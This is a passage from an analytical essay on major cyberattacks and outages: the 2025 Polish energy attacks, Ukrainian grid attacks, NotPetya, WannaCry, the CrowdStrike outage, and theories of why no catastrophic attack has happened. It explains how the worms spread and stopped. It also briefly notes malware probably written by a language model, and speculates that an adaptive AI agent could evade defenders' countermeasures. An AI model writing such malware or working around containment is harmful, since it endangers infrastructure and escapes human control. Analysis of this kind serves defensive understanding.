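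The large heat and power plant had a longer history with intruders. Someone was inside its network by the spring of 2025, looking at industrial systems and stealing passwords. CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the same people came back late in the year, though it considered this likely. On 29 December the attackers tried to spread a wiper through the plant's computers. Security software recognized it and blocked it, and the heating stayed on. (They used a different wiper on the manufacturing company, one that a language model had probably written for the most part.)

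The most serious physical effect became public only in August 2026, when CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* described an attack on a smaller heat and power plant that serves 50,000 residents. The intruders started from a wind farm and crossed a private mobile network that a distribution company used to communicate with scattered sites. Any device on the network could connect to any other, including a controller at the plant that still had its default password. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* points out that the farm and the plant were otherwise unrelated.

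The intruders reached the plant's network on 18 December and studied it for about a week. At around seven in the morning on the 29th, they stopped the steam turbine and the water treatment system by halting their controllers, and locked the staff out with new passwords. About half an hour later, the staff began to reset the controllers and reload their programs from backups. The attackers stayed in the network until after ten. The plant was down for only a short time, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

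At first the staff did not know that the plant had been attacked. They blamed the stoppage on contractors who were doing maintenance that day and reported it for information only. CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other attacks that morning, and it took more than three months to work out what had happened.

CERT Polska blamed the FSB, Russia's security service, for the attack on Poland's grid, and Britain and the European Union did the same in July 2026, according to The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack*. The security firms ESET and Dragos had attributed the attack to Sandworm, though ESET allowed that another group might have prepared it, The Hacker News reported.

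Polish politicians described the danger more strongly than the technical reports support. Prime Minister Donald Tusk said that the attacks were not "massive" and could not have caused a total blackout, but that 500,000 people would have lost electricity had they succeeded, according to Insurance Journal's *Polish Premier Blames Russia for Cyberattack on Energy Facilties* (2026). A senior minister said Poland had come "very close" to a blackout. CERT Polska's January report gives a figure similar to Tusk's, but for customers who get heat from the large plant, though Tusk may have had other evidence. Losing heat in a snowstorm could be more dangerous than losing light, so the politicians may not have exaggerated the harm, but they seem to have described a possible loss of heat as a loss of electricity.

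### How the attacks resemble each other

| Attack | What stopped | Who lost supply | What ended or prevented the outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | At least 27 substations | About 225,000 customers, for up to six hours | Crews restored power by hand |
| Kyiv, December 2016 | One transmission substation | A fifth of the city's consumption, for an hour | Operators restored power; the attack on the relays failed |
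| Ukraine, April 2022 | No confirmed outage | Nobody, with up to 2 million people at risk | The attack failed |
| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | Remote control of at least 30 sites | Nobody | Generation continued without remote control |
| Large Polish heat and power plant, 2025 | No interruption of heating | Nobody | Security software blocked the wiper |
| Smaller Polish heat and power plant, 2025 | A steam turbine and water treatment | Nobody | Staff reloaded the controllers from backups |

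Most of these attacks took a lot of preparation. The intruders in Ukraine prepared from the spring of 2015 until that December, and someone had access to the large Polish plant from March to July 2025 and again at the end of the year. Russian hackers have worked on Ukraine's grid for years, but the public reports on single attacks describe months of work. Long preparation isn't always necessary, since the attackers at the smaller Polish plant went from first access to shutdown in only 11 days, though that excludes the time they spent getting into the wind farm.

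The attackers also had to adapt their work to the equipment at each site, so getting into one did not automatically get them into the next. In 2015 they learned how three control systems worked and wrote destructive software for particular devices. In Poland they damaged operators' computers where they knew the password and failed where someone had changed it. At the smaller plant they could not connect to one group of motor drives, probably because they had not studied the drives closely enough.

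But that obstacle is weaker than it used to be. Many of the Polish farms used the same equipment with the same default passwords, which is probably why the attackers could damage 30 of them in a day. CERT Polska found that the mobile-network fault was common in Poland and believes it is widespread abroad. E-ISAC and SANS wrote in 2016 that nothing about the Ukrainian attack was inherently specific to Ukraine. Yet the attackers in Poland did not cut off anyone's power, so reaching many sites does not by itself cause a large blackout. A later section covers the reasons, which go beyond the power grid.

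Workers on site also did much to limit the damage. Ukrainian crews used manual switches, and staff at the smaller Polish plant used good backups without waiting to find out what had gone wrong. Neither remedy required removing the intruders first.

### Blackouts with other causes

Johansmeyer compared the 2015 attack, which he considers the most damaging cyberattack on a grid so far, with two blackouts that hackers didn't cause. He mainly asked whether a cyberattack could black out a country and set off riots, and he found it very unlikely.

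| Blackout | Cause | People or households without power | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northeastern United States and Canada, 2003 | Probably damage to a transmission line | About 50 million people | At least 29 hours |
| Louisiana, 2021 | Hurricane Ida | More than 1 million households | More than a week for many |
| Ukraine, 2015 | Cyberattack | About 230,000 people | One to six hours |

The Ukrainian attack caused at most 1.4 million person-hours without power. The 2003 blackout caused about 1.45 billion, roughly a thousand times as many, if everyone affected was without power for 29 hours. Johansmeyer's figure of 230,000 people in Ukraine may count customers instead, and many Americans got their power back sooner, but after correcting for both, the 2003 total would still be several hundred times larger. Hurricane Ida also contributed to more than 80 deaths, some of them from heat.

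Johansmeyer also found that only eight of the 873 state cyber operations listed by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research group, from 2005 to 2023 destroyed data or sabotaged equipment at energy sites. Such a list will miss some attacks. The attack on the smaller Polish plant was nearly blamed on a contractor's mistake, and other operators have presumably made the same error without ever discovering it. Companies also often blame hackers for ordinary faults, which is why the SANS investigators at first doubted the Ukrainian claims. Johansmeyer argues that attacks missing from the list probably did little harm. This is likely true of harm to the public, since a large blackout is hard to overlook, but the list could more easily miss attacks that nearly caused one.

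Johansmeyer is less convincing when he disputes a 2015 Lloyd's of London estimate that a cyberattack cutting off power to 93 million people would cost between $243 billion and more than $1 trillion. The 2003 blackout affected about half as many people and cost less than $10 billion, and he can't see how doubling the number of people would raise the cost more than 24 times. But the cost also depends on how long a blackout lasts. A week without power costs much more than seven times the cost of a single day if food spoils, hospitals run out of fuel and factories lose orders. The Lloyd's estimate could still be far too high, but comparing the number of people affected isn't enough to show that.

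The comparison also depends on the effects of a cyberattack usually being quick to reverse, as Johansmeyer says openly. A hurricane breaks poles and wires, while the hackers of 2015 left the main power equipment intact. He concludes that an outage from a cyberattack is unlikely to last a week. That follows from the attacks that have succeeded, but it would not apply to one that destroyed transformers, and the attackers in Kyiv seem to have been attempting something similar. The attempted attack of April 2022 was also meant to hinder recovery. If it had succeeded, it would have cut off about as many people as Hurricane Ida did in Louisiana, assuming two people per household, though probably for a much shorter time.

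### Reasons to expect worse

The December 2025 attacks in Poland make it harder to believe that the attackers were holding back or mostly wanted to send a message, as anyone who took comfort from the earlier attacks could argue. The attackers damaged controllers so badly that they would not start, tried to wipe a heating plant's computers in midwinter, and erased their tracks in ways that also delayed repairs. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) calls this the first cyberattack on Poland's energy sector with a purely destructive aim.

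The attacks in Poland also cast doubt on Clapper's 2013 forecast, which rested partly on the judgment that Russia was unlikely to attack outside a war or a crisis over its vital interests. Poland is a NATO member and was not at war with Russia. One could reply that Poland supports Ukraine, that Russia regards the war as vital, and that Clapper was forecasting only the next two years. Even so, Russia was willing to risk cutting off heat to civilians in a NATO country, and the public penalties so far have been condemnation and sanctions.

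Manual recovery may not work everywhere. Ukrainian utilities were used to blackouts from ordinary equipment failures and had crews who knew how to switch substations by hand. Many American utilities are more automated and have less practice with manual switching. Robert Lee, one of the investigators behind the E-ISAC and SANS analysis, has argued that the American grid would be harder to take down than Ukraine's but might also be harder to restore.

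This is an expert's judgment, and no attack has tested it. American utilities restore power after hurricanes, so they have plenty of people who can repair a damaged grid. But an attacker can wipe the computers that show operators where the damage is, which storms rarely do, and can stay in the computer network during repairs.

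## NotPetya and other failures that spread by themselves

The hackers who attacked the Ukrainian and Polish grids had to study each site's equipment before they could do much damage there. Office computers are easier to attack in bulk, because millions of them run the same software and a program that disables one will often disable the others. Engineers call it a correlated failure when many systems break together because they share a component. NotPetya is the costliest deliberate correlated failure of the past ten years.

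### How NotPetya worked

The attackers broke into the systems of the company that made M.E.Doc, an accounting program that most companies paying taxes in Ukraine had somewhere on their networks. They replaced an ordinary update with an installer for NotPetya. On 27 June 2017, computers running M.E.Doc automatically checked for updates and installed NotPetya. Nobody at these companies had to open a suspicious email or make any other mistake.

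NotPetya spread from that first computer through the company's network as a worm. Weaver (2017), in *Thoughts on the NotPetya Ransomware Attack*, counted three methods of spreading. One used EternalBlue, an NSA-developed exploit that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had leaked that April. Microsoft had already released a patch for the flaw, but many companies had not installed it. The other two methods abused the tools and privileges that administrators use to manage Windows machines. NotPetya searched an infected computer's memory for passwords, and if it found an administrator's, it could log in to other machines, even fully patched ones. Weaver suspected that this contributed more to the worm's speed than missing patches did.

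NotPetya infected 10,000 machines at the American drug company Merck within 90 seconds and 20,000 within five minutes, according to a court opinion that PropertyCasualty360 (2023) summarizes. It eventually infected more than 40,000. No security team could have met, agreed on a response and disconnected the network within those first five minutes.

Ten minutes to an hour after infecting a computer, NotPetya restarted it and encrypted its files, so that nobody could read them without a key. Weaver explains that the delay has to be tuned because a machine that is disabled at once can't infect others, while too long a delay gives people time to react. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but the attackers had not designed it to keep track of the keys, so they could not have restored the files for anyone who paid. They collected only about $10,000. In practice, victims had to erase their computers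 and start again.

NotPetya generally spread through companies' internal networks, not from one company to another over the internet. A multinational's internal network covers many countries, so one computer in a Ukrainian office could infect the rest of the firm. In this way NotPetya reached at least 64 countries, according to a summary by the New Jersey Courts. Minárik records in *NotPetya (2017)* that about 80 percent of the affected systems were in Ukraine. NotPetya disrupted much of the government there and took the Chernobyl nuclear plant's radiation monitoring system offline.

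Weaver estimated that he could have built the worm in a month with two or three good programmers, an isolated test network, and one more person to keep rebuilding that network. If he is roughly right, building NotPetya took far less work than the Ukrainian blackout of 2015, which needed about 20 people and more than six months. But his estimate leaves out the break-in at M.E.Doc's maker, and the attackers could hardly have reached so many companies without it.

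He also thought that someone could "easily" adapt NotPetya, "with a few changes", to deliver an attack that would black out the United States. The grid attacks make this hard to believe, since a worm that reached a hundred power companies in an hour would still not be tailored to each one's equipment.

### What it cost

Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020), in *Pirates without Borders*, collected the losses that large listed companies outside Ukraine and Russia reported.

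| Company | Business | Reported loss | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merck | Drugs | $670 million | Manufacturing, research and sales stopped, and it could not fill some vaccine orders |
| FedEx | Delivery | $400 million | Its European subsidiary TNT still ran partly by hand six weeks later |
| Maersk | Shipping | $300 million | It reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days |
| Mondelez | Food | $180 million | It spent $84 million of this on investigating and restoring its systems |
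| Reckitt Benckiser | Consumer goods | $117 million | Production, shipping and invoicing stopped at several sites |
| Nuance | Dictation software for hospitals | $92 million | It lost $68 million in revenue |
| Beiersdorf | Skin care | $43 million | Some sales slipped into the next quarter |
| WPP | Advertising | $15 million | Its systems were not fully integrated, which limited the damage |

These losses add up to $1.8 billion, but other figures for the same companies are higher. Merck claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers, according to SecurityWeek's *Court Rules in Favor of Merck in $1.4 Billion Insurance Claim*, and the Irregular Warfare Initiative puts FedEx's loss at roughly $1 billion. American prosecutors support the lower figures. When they charged six Russian military intelligence officers in 2020, they put the combined losses of Merck, TNT and a Pennsylvania hospital group at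 nearly $1 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*.

In February 2018, the White House publicly called NotPetya the "most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history", though some older worms may have cost more. It put the damage only at "billions of dollars", according to Government Executive's *White House Threatens ‘Consequences’ for 2017 Russian Cyberattack* (2018). Johansmeyer describes a more precise figure, $10 billion, as the official American estimate. The listed companies account for less than a fifth of that. The rest would have to come from Ukraine, private firms, public bodies, and uninfected companies that depended on infected ones.

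Crosignani and his coauthors tried to measure the losses of that last group. They compared 233 customers and 320 suppliers of the infected companies with similar firms that had no such connection. For example, they would compare a manufacturer that shipped with Maersk to one that used another shipping line. After the attack, the customers' annual operating profits fell by 1.3 percent of their assets relative to the comparison group, about a quarter of what a typical firm in the sample earned. The researchers estimate the customers' total loss at $7.3 billion, four times what the infected companies lost.

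The $7.3 billion figure is very uncertain. The standard error on the 1.3 percent is 0.6 percentage points, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 2.5 percent, which puts the total anywhere from under $1 billion to about $14 billion. The study calls its estimate conservative, and the drop in profits appears in every version of the comparison, so there probably was a real loss. But the estimate is too imprecise to support "four times" as a general rule for how cyberattacks spread through an economy.

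The damage spread from the infected companies to their customers and then largely stopped. Customers with one to four suppliers in the infected company's industry lost 2.9 percent of their assets, while those with five or more lost nothing measurable. Neither the infected companies' suppliers nor the customers' own customers suffered a significant loss. The affected customers used their cash and drew on bank credit, and they did not cut jobs or investment compared with similar firms. According to the study, this happened during an economic expansion, when banks were willing to lend. The same attack during a financial crisis might have done more lasting harm.

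Financial losses don't measure all of the harm. Heritage Valley, a Pennsylvania hospital group, lost the computer systems it used for surgery, heart care and radiology for about a week. Prosecutors called this a threat to public health but did not allege that anyone had died.

NotPetya therefore meets three of the five criteria for a cyber Pearl Harbor. It was a surprise, it had a hostile attacker, and its effects in Ukraine were national. It did not kill large numbers of people or destroy much besides data.

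### Did the attackers mean to hit the whole world?

People often describe NotPetya as a weapon that Russia used against Ukraine and lost control of. There is decent evidence for this. The hackers behind it had been attacking Ukraine for years, and most of the infected systems were there. Fortune (2017) reported that a senior Ukrainian police official thought the country's computers were very likely the main target. Minárik believes the attackers limited the worm to internal networks to keep it more targeted. The worm also infected Russian companies, including the oil company Rosneft, and the Russian military presumably did not want that.

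Roel Schouwenberg, a security researcher, disputed this account in Vice. The attackers knew Ukraine well and had been inside M.E.Doc's systems for some time, so they would have known that foreign companies used the program. He saw no evidence that they had tried to spare those companies, and thought they may even have wanted to punish firms for doing business in Ukraine. He conceded he couldn't prove this, and said nobody could settle the question without seeing the attackers' plans. Those plans are unlikely to be released, since the Kremlin denies involvement.

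The worm's design doesn't show whether the attackers meant to cause damage outside Ukraine either. It spread only inside company networks, which protected firms with no connection to Ukraine but let it reach the headquarters of multinationals whose Ukrainian offices were badly separated from the rest of the network. The White House called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate", which is probably the safest description. The attackers may not have planned to stop work at a vaccine factory in another country, but they had reason to expect damage of that kind.

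This affects how well NotPetya serves as a precedent for AI systems escaping human control. If Schouwenberg is right, the attackers got roughly what they wanted, and the case mostly shows how much damage a careless or vindictive government will accept. The Russian victims are the best evidence that the worm spread further than its makers wanted. On either account, nobody chose the victims one by one after the release, and Weaver points out that even a poorly made worm is out of its maker's control once it is on the internet.

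### WannaCry and the web address that stopped it

On 12 May 2017, six weeks before NotPetya, another worm, WannaCry, used the same leaked exploit. It locked computers and demanded a ransom. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, spreading to as many as 10,000 an hour, according to Columbia SIPA (2022). The risk-modelling firm Cyence estimated the losses at $4 billion.

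The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), which covers England's National Health Service (NHS), is the best account of what WannaCry did to one large organization. The worm was not aimed at the NHS, but it disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 hospital trusts. Infected machines locked staff out at only 34 of these. The other 46 were disrupted mostly by precautions, such as shutting down email before anyone could tell them whether they needed to. The worm also infected 595 family doctors' practices.

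Officials identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the true number at more than 19,000. Five hospitals had to send some emergency patients elsewhere, but 20 of the 25 infected trusts that provided acute care kept treating emergencies through the weekend. No NHS organization paid the ransom. When the auditors reported that October, the Department of Health did not know what the disruption had cost, and nobody had collected data on how many ambulances had gone to other hospitals.

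A security researcher stopped the attack on its first evening. Before locking a computer, WannaCry tried to contact a particular web address, and it locked the computer only if the address didn't respond. Once the researcher registered the address, it responded and the worm stopped locking machines. The auditors found 21 more trusts whose computers had contacted the address but had not been locked. Some were probably infected too late for the worm to do harm, though others may only have been checking the address as part of their own security work. Most of the trusts that lost access were in the regions that WannaCry reached early in the day.

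Relying on this kind of luck would be a mistake. WannaCry's makers had erred by leaving in a switch that a stranger could use to stop it, and NotPetya had no such switch. The NHS could also have protected itself with fairly simple measures. It had warned trusts in March and April to install the patch, but had no way to find out whether they had done so. Inspectors had checked security at 88 trusts before the attack, and all of them had failed.

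WannaCry was also a very public warning about EternalBlue, yet millions of computers still lacked the patch when NotPetya arrived six weeks later. This counts against the hope that a moderate disaster will frighten everyone into preparing for a worse one, though six weeks is a short time for a large company to update all its machines.

### The CrowdStrike outage

The widest of these failures came from a security company's update, not from an attacker or a worm. CrowdStrike, an American company, makes security software called a sensor, which runs on customers' computers and looks for intruders. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a small file describing new kinds of suspicious behavior. The sensor expected 20 pieces of data, but the file supplied 21, according to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024). As a result, the sensor tried to read memory it should not have accessed, and Windows crashed.

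CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that a program meant to check such files had a bug and approved this one. CrowdStrike released new versions of the sensor itself in stages, starting with its own computers, and let customers stay one or two versions behind. It did not take the same precautions with these smaller files, because it wanted to respond quickly to new threats. The company also trusted this file because four earlier ones of the same type had worked.

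CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. *The worst IT catastrophe ever* (Doan and Day, 2024) reported that it had crashed 8.5 million devices by then. That is more than 40 times as many computers as WannaCry infected, but less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. Airlines and many other businesses still stopped because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services, according to a Microsoft post quoted by GeekWire. The number of machines affected can be a poor guide to the harm when the failures are concentrated in critical services.

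The repair was simple but slow, because someone had to start each machine in a special mode and delete one file. Many computers were working again within hours, and ten days later about 99 percent of the sensors were back online. The number online normally varies by about 1 percent from week to week, so the recovery was more or less complete. CrowdStrike now sends these files out in stages and gives customers more control over when they receive them.

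### What decides how bad it gets

| | WannaCry | NotPetya | CrowdStrike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared software | Windows without a patch | M.E.Doc and Windows | CrowdStrike's sensor on Windows |
| Speed | Up to 10,000 computers an hour | 20,000 computers at Merck in five minutes | 8.5 million devices in 78 minutes |
| Could victims undo the damage? | The attackers offered a key for a ransom | No | Yes, by deleting one file |
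| What limited it | A researcher registered a web address | It rarely left company networks | The company withdrew the file |
| Recovery | About a week for NHS services | Ten days to reinstall Maersk's computers, more than six weeks at TNT | Ten days for about 99 percent of sensors |

Shared software limits how far a failure can spread. NotPetya could reach only companies with some connection to M.E.Doc, and CrowdStrike's file could reach only the company's customers. Speed determines how many of those companies a failure reaches before someone stops it. WannaCry took hours to spread, which gave a researcher time to intervene, while NotPetya had disabled much of Merck's network before anyone there could have understood the problem. An update that a vendor sends directly to every customer can spread faster than either worm because it doesn't have to search for new machines to infect.

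How easily victims can undo the damage seems to affect the cost at least as much as the number of machines does. Merck's reported loss was about $17,000 per infected machine, and Maersk's was about $6,000 per server or PC it reinstalled. Johansmeyer's higher estimate for all four cyber catastrophes of 2023 and 2024 is $10 billion, and even if the CrowdStrike outage had caused all of it, the cost would be less than $1,200 per device. These comparisons are crude, because a computer in a drug factory is worth more to its owner than an airport screen. Still, much of the difference is probably because CrowdStrike's customers could recover by deleting a file instead of rebuilding a network.

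The time needed to rebuild depends on how well an organization can work without its computers. Maersk handled 80 percent of its usual volume by hand while it reinstalled everything, and NHS staff used pen and paper and their own phones. Ukrainian crews had similarly closed breakers by hand in 2015. Maersk could also buy equipment and hire outside help because most other companies were still working, an advantage it would have lost in a larger attack. If a hundred companies of its size had needed the same engineers in the same week, rebuilding might have taken months instead of ten days.

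Nobody has yet combined the reach of the CrowdStrike outage with the permanent damage of NotPetya. To do so, an attacker would have to take over a large vendor's update system, as the Russians did with a small vendor's, and send out a wiper. At Maersk's cost per machine, destroying the data on the 8.5 million devices hit by the CrowdStrike outage would cost about $50 billion, not counting the added cost of any shortage of people to repair them. That would be several times worse than NotPetya and would badly disrupt hospitals and airlines. The loss would still be smaller than that from one bad year of natural disasters, and the machines would survive.

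Both those who warn of catastrophe and those who dismiss such warnings can find support in these cases. A few programmers made malware that damaged companies in dozens of countries faster than anyone could respond, and it probably spread further than they intended. Yet the victims repaired the damage in days or weeks, and economists needed careful statistics to detect its effect on other companies.

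The recovery was easier because worms follow fixed instructions. After the researcher registered WannaCry's web address, the copies already in circulation kept checking it and shutting down. NotPetya did not hide in Maersk's backups when the company began reinstalling its servers, or look for a new way in when administrators changed their passwords. Its makers could have written a new version, but that would have given defenders more time to work. An AI agent that could notice these countermeasures and work around them would remove that advantage, so the quick repairs of 2017 and 2024 are weaker evidence about such a system than about another worm.

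## Why the large attack did not come

Hackers can do a lot of damage, as NotPetya showed when it disabled computers in dozens of countries within hours. Scholars and officials have offered five main explanations for why no cyber Pearl Harbor has happened. A large attack might gain the attacker too little, or be too hard to carry out. Governments might fear retaliation, criminals might prefer money, and defenders might have prepared in time.

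All five explanations could be true of different attackers, but they lead to different forecasts. If a large attack is useless, attackers will probably continue not to launch one. If a government has one ready and is waiting for a war, we can infer little from thirty-five years without a large attack about what will happen when that war starts.

### An attacker would gain little

In his 2012 article "Cyber War Will Not Take Place", the political scientist Thomas Rid argued that an act of war has to be violent, serve as a means to an end and have a political purpose, and that no cyberattack had met all three conditions. "There was no and there is no Pearl Harbor of cyberwar," he concluded, according to The Wilson Quarterly (2012).

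Rid's argument is largely about what to call these attacks, and it doesn't explain why nobody has launched a bigger one. In *The Myth of Cyberwar*, Gartzke (2013) objected that cyberattacks could replace war even if they don't meet its definition. He asked what an attacker would gain, and argued that people who warn of cyberwar list what attackers could do but rarely consider their motives. He gave the example of a driver waiting at a crossing, who could kill the pedestrians in front of the car. They walk past without worrying because the driver has no reason to do it.

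Governments use force to take something or to make an enemy give in. Hackers can't occupy territory, and Gartzke thinks they are also bad at coercion. A threat works only if the target believes it, but an attacker who proves it can break into a power grid also shows the owner what to repair. An attacker who stays anonymous avoids retaliation, but then the victim doesn't know whom to make concessions to.

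An attacker could still strike without making demands, but the damage is usually temporary. A blackout is most useful to a country whose army is ready to move while the power is out. Gartzke therefore expected cyberattacks to help strong militaries more than the small groups that many warnings described.

Russia's record in Ukraine before the full-scale invasion fits this explanation well. *The Subversive Trilemma* (Maschmeyer, 2021) examines five Russian operations in Ukraine between 2014 and 2017: an attempt to disrupt an election, the two attacks on the grid, NotPetya, and a smaller successor called BadRabbit. Russia wanted to stop Ukraine from moving closer to the European Union, but Ukraine's agreement with the EU took full effect two months after NotPetya. Ukraine lost about 0.015 percent of a day's electricity in the 2015 blackout, and only a few local news outlets covered it, none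 on the front page.

But showing that an attack is a bad idea doesn't show that nobody will try it. Japan's leaders knew that they would lose a total war with the United States. They attacked Pearl Harbor hoping for a limited war, and got a total one.

Gartzke also concedes in a footnote that aggression would be everywhere if attackers benefited from the harm itself. His examples are vampires and zombies, but the same reasoning would apply to a terrorist group that wanted mass death for its own sake.

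### Physical damage takes rare knowledge

The United States and Israel used the Stuxnet worm to damage centrifuges in a guarded Iranian plant with software alone. In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare*, Lindsay (2013) came close to concluding that the attack showed the warnings were wrong, although it had at first looked like proof that they were right. He argued that turning malware into a weapon is complicated enough to make attack harder, and defense easier, than people generally assume. He also thought that cyber weapons add only marginally to the power that strong countries already have over weak ones.

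Slayton (2017) explains in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* that breaking into a computer is cheap, but sabotaging a machine through it also requires understanding the machine. Engineers pass on much of that knowledge without writing it down, so a hacker can't copy it from a server. Someone has to spy on the plant in person, which is expensive and risky. Slayton concludes that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, and that it delayed Iran's nuclear program by less than three months.

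She doesn't find this entirely reassuring. Both sides valued the nuclear program far more than they spent on attacking or defending it, so a determined attacker may be willing to spend that much again.

The 2016 Kyiv attack shows how a small gap in knowledge can spoil a long operation. By Maschmeyer's count, the hackers had worked toward it for 31 months, but they had missed that the control system reversed network addresses, so some of their commands came out as nonsense. The 2025 attacks in Poland fit this pattern less well, because default passwords saved the hackers much of the preparation. But the turbines survived, so Slayton's point about machinery partly holds.

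### Maschmeyer's trilemma

Maschmeyer combined several of these limits into one theory. He treats hacking as a form of subversion, like planting a spy, because the attacker secretly turns the victim's own systems against the victim. Such an attacker wants speed, intensity and control:

- Speed is the time from the start of the operation until it takes effect.
- Intensity covers how badly each target suffers and how many targets there are.
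- Control means command over the victim's system and over what happens as a result.

Improving the speed, scale or control of a cyberattack tends to make the other two worse. A hurried attacker has less time to study the target and makes more mistakes. A larger operation touches more systems, so someone is more likely to notice it early. An operation that has to avoid unintended damage takes longer to prepare and usually has to stay small.

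NotPetya and BadRabbit make a useful comparison because the same Russian group built both from largely the same code.

| | NotPetya, June 2017 | BadRabbit, October 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 6 months | 12 months |
| How it spread | By itself | Victims clicked on a fake software update |
| Encryption | Irreversible | Reversible |
| Reach | About 500,000 computers in Ukraine alone, by one expert's estimate | About 200 targets, mostly in Russia and Ukraine |
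| Cost to Ukraine | About 0.5 percent of national output | Too little to measure |

The group carried out NotPetya quickly and with intense effects, but lost control of where the worm went. It kept control of BadRabbit, but that operation took twice as long and achieved almost nothing.

The comparison is less clear than the table suggests. The hackers seem to have started BadRabbit in September 2016, three months before NotPetya, so they were working on both at once and may not have spent the extra months on control. About 65 percent of BadRabbit's victims were in Russia, which is odd for a Russian operation that was supposedly under control. Maschmeyer argues that the hackers were already inside the Ukrainian infrastructure they cared about and used the rest as a decoy. That is possible, but it makes the theory hard to test.

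NotPetya is a bigger problem for his argument because, as he concedes, it measurably shifted the balance of power between the two countries, which none of the other four operations did. He replies that the scale was accidental and that Russia faced American sanctions and criminal charges for it.

But an attacker who doesn't mind hitting bystanders loses very little by giving up control. The trilemma would still make it hard for that attacker to wreck a particular turbine on a particular day, but it would be much less of an obstacle to wiping as many computers as possible.

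Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer’s “Subversion Trilemma”*, objected that Maschmeyer had ignored several key factors when he judged cyber operations to be of limited use. Maschmeyer (2022), in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, replied that hackers always face these trade-offs because they depend on secrecy, and that their operations become less effective as the goal becomes more important and more urgent. If so, a cyber Pearl Harbor is close to the worst use of hacking, since it has to be enormous, come at the right moment and succeed the first time.

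He wrote in 2021 that the group behind NotPetya had abandoned disruptive attacks on Ukraine after BadRabbit and gone back to spying, but within a year it was attacking the Ukrainian grid again. Its behavior in the quiet years was a poor guide to what it would do once there was a war.

### Governments hold back

Some governments may be able to carry out a large attack but choose not to. The usual example is Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese government hackers. In February 2024 American security agencies announced that the group had broken into the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organizations, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt services in a crisis or a war, because the choice of targets made little sense for ordinary spying. Nobody has publicly tied the group to any disruption of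 those services.

In 2026, Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA and of the military's Cyber Command, gave the standard explanation for such restraint. According to Axios' *The Big One*, he said governments know that attacking the United States directly is risky because the Americans would respond and are "not going to respond necessarily only in cyberspace".

States may well be holding back large attacks they could carry out, but Volt Typhoon is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The Chinese hackers were mainly in office networks, and Slayton considers it expensive to move from there into the control systems and break something. China may be holding back a devastating attack, or it may have good access but no reliable way to do lasting damage with it. Outsiders can't tell which. If US agencies are right about the purpose of the access, China intends to hold back only until a war.

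Attackers also have little experience of the retaliation they supposedly fear. Reid (2019), in *The Birth of a Domain*, found no record of a cyberattack provoking a state to retaliate with conventional forces. Israel came close to an exception in May 2019, when it bombed a building in Gaza that it said Hamas's hackers were using, but the two sides were already exchanging fire. Russia's punishment for NotPetya was mainly sanctions and indictments. Reid also found no recorded deaths from cyberattacks up to then, so perhaps none had been severe enough to provoke military retaliation. In that case the threat of such retaliation may be very effective at deterring worse attacks, but nobody has tested it.

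Lindsay's account of deterrence would explain much of this. He argues that cyber options are most attractive when deterrence is intact. If he is right, governments hack one another partly because they are afraid to do anything worse, and we would expect many small attacks and no large one.

Another reason for governments to hold back is that an exploit loses much of its value after its first use, because the victims study it and the software's maker releases a patch. Kevin Mandia, who founded the security firm Mandiant, told Axios that he expects a major attack to hit a few targets or one industry. He sees no sense in an attacker using its best tools on everything at once, as Panetta's worst case would require.

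Neither reason would prevent accidental escalation or an attack made out of desperation. The former officials and experts Axios interviewed tended to think accidental escalation was at least as likely as a targeted attack. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, went further and said that an attack on an unprecedented scale was "assured", perhaps within one year or five. He named Russia as a possible culprit because he considers it more desperate than China.

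### Criminals want money

Rivero points out in *Stop waiting for a "cyber Pearl Harbor"* that spies or criminals carry out most harmful hacks. Spies want to stay unnoticed, while criminals need victims who still function well enough to pay and would rather not have a military pursuing them.

The attack on Colonial Pipeline in May 2021 fits this explanation. Ransomware infected the company's office computers, and the company shut down a pipeline that carries nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. It paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. The gang said it wanted money and hadn't meant to cause problems for society, and it promised to choose its targets more carefully. Within weeks, the gang announced it was closing, and American investigators recovered part of the ransom. The pipeline restarted within a week, although the lead article in the US Army's *Cyber Defense Review* called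 the episode cybersecurity's "Pearl Harbor moment".

Hospitals fit this explanation much less well, because ransomware gangs have kept attacking them even though the attacks probably kill patients. The wish for payment seems to discourage criminals from causing a national emergency, but it doesn't stop them from accepting some deaths. It also doesn't restrain criminals who misjudge the effects of their attacks, as the gang that attacked Colonial Pipeline apparently did.

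### Did the warnings prevent it?

One explanation, which flatters the people who gave the warnings, is that everyone listened. According to Rivero, Panetta later described his choice of words as "a club across the head" for people who wouldn't pay attention. If the warnings led to better defenses and those defenses stopped the attack, the lack of an attack is a success for Panetta. This is hard to test, because the record would look the same whether someone prevented a disaster or none was coming.

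The year 2000 date bug allows a rough test of this kind of argument. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. Experts warned that power, banking and transport might fail, and Americans alone spent roughly $100 billion on repairs. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

Italy, Russia and South Korea had spent far less, and the United States was worried enough about Russia to let some of its embassy staff leave before the new year. None of the three had noticeably worse problems than the countries that had spent heavily. So the frightening forecasts were probably wrong, and much of the money probably bought very little.

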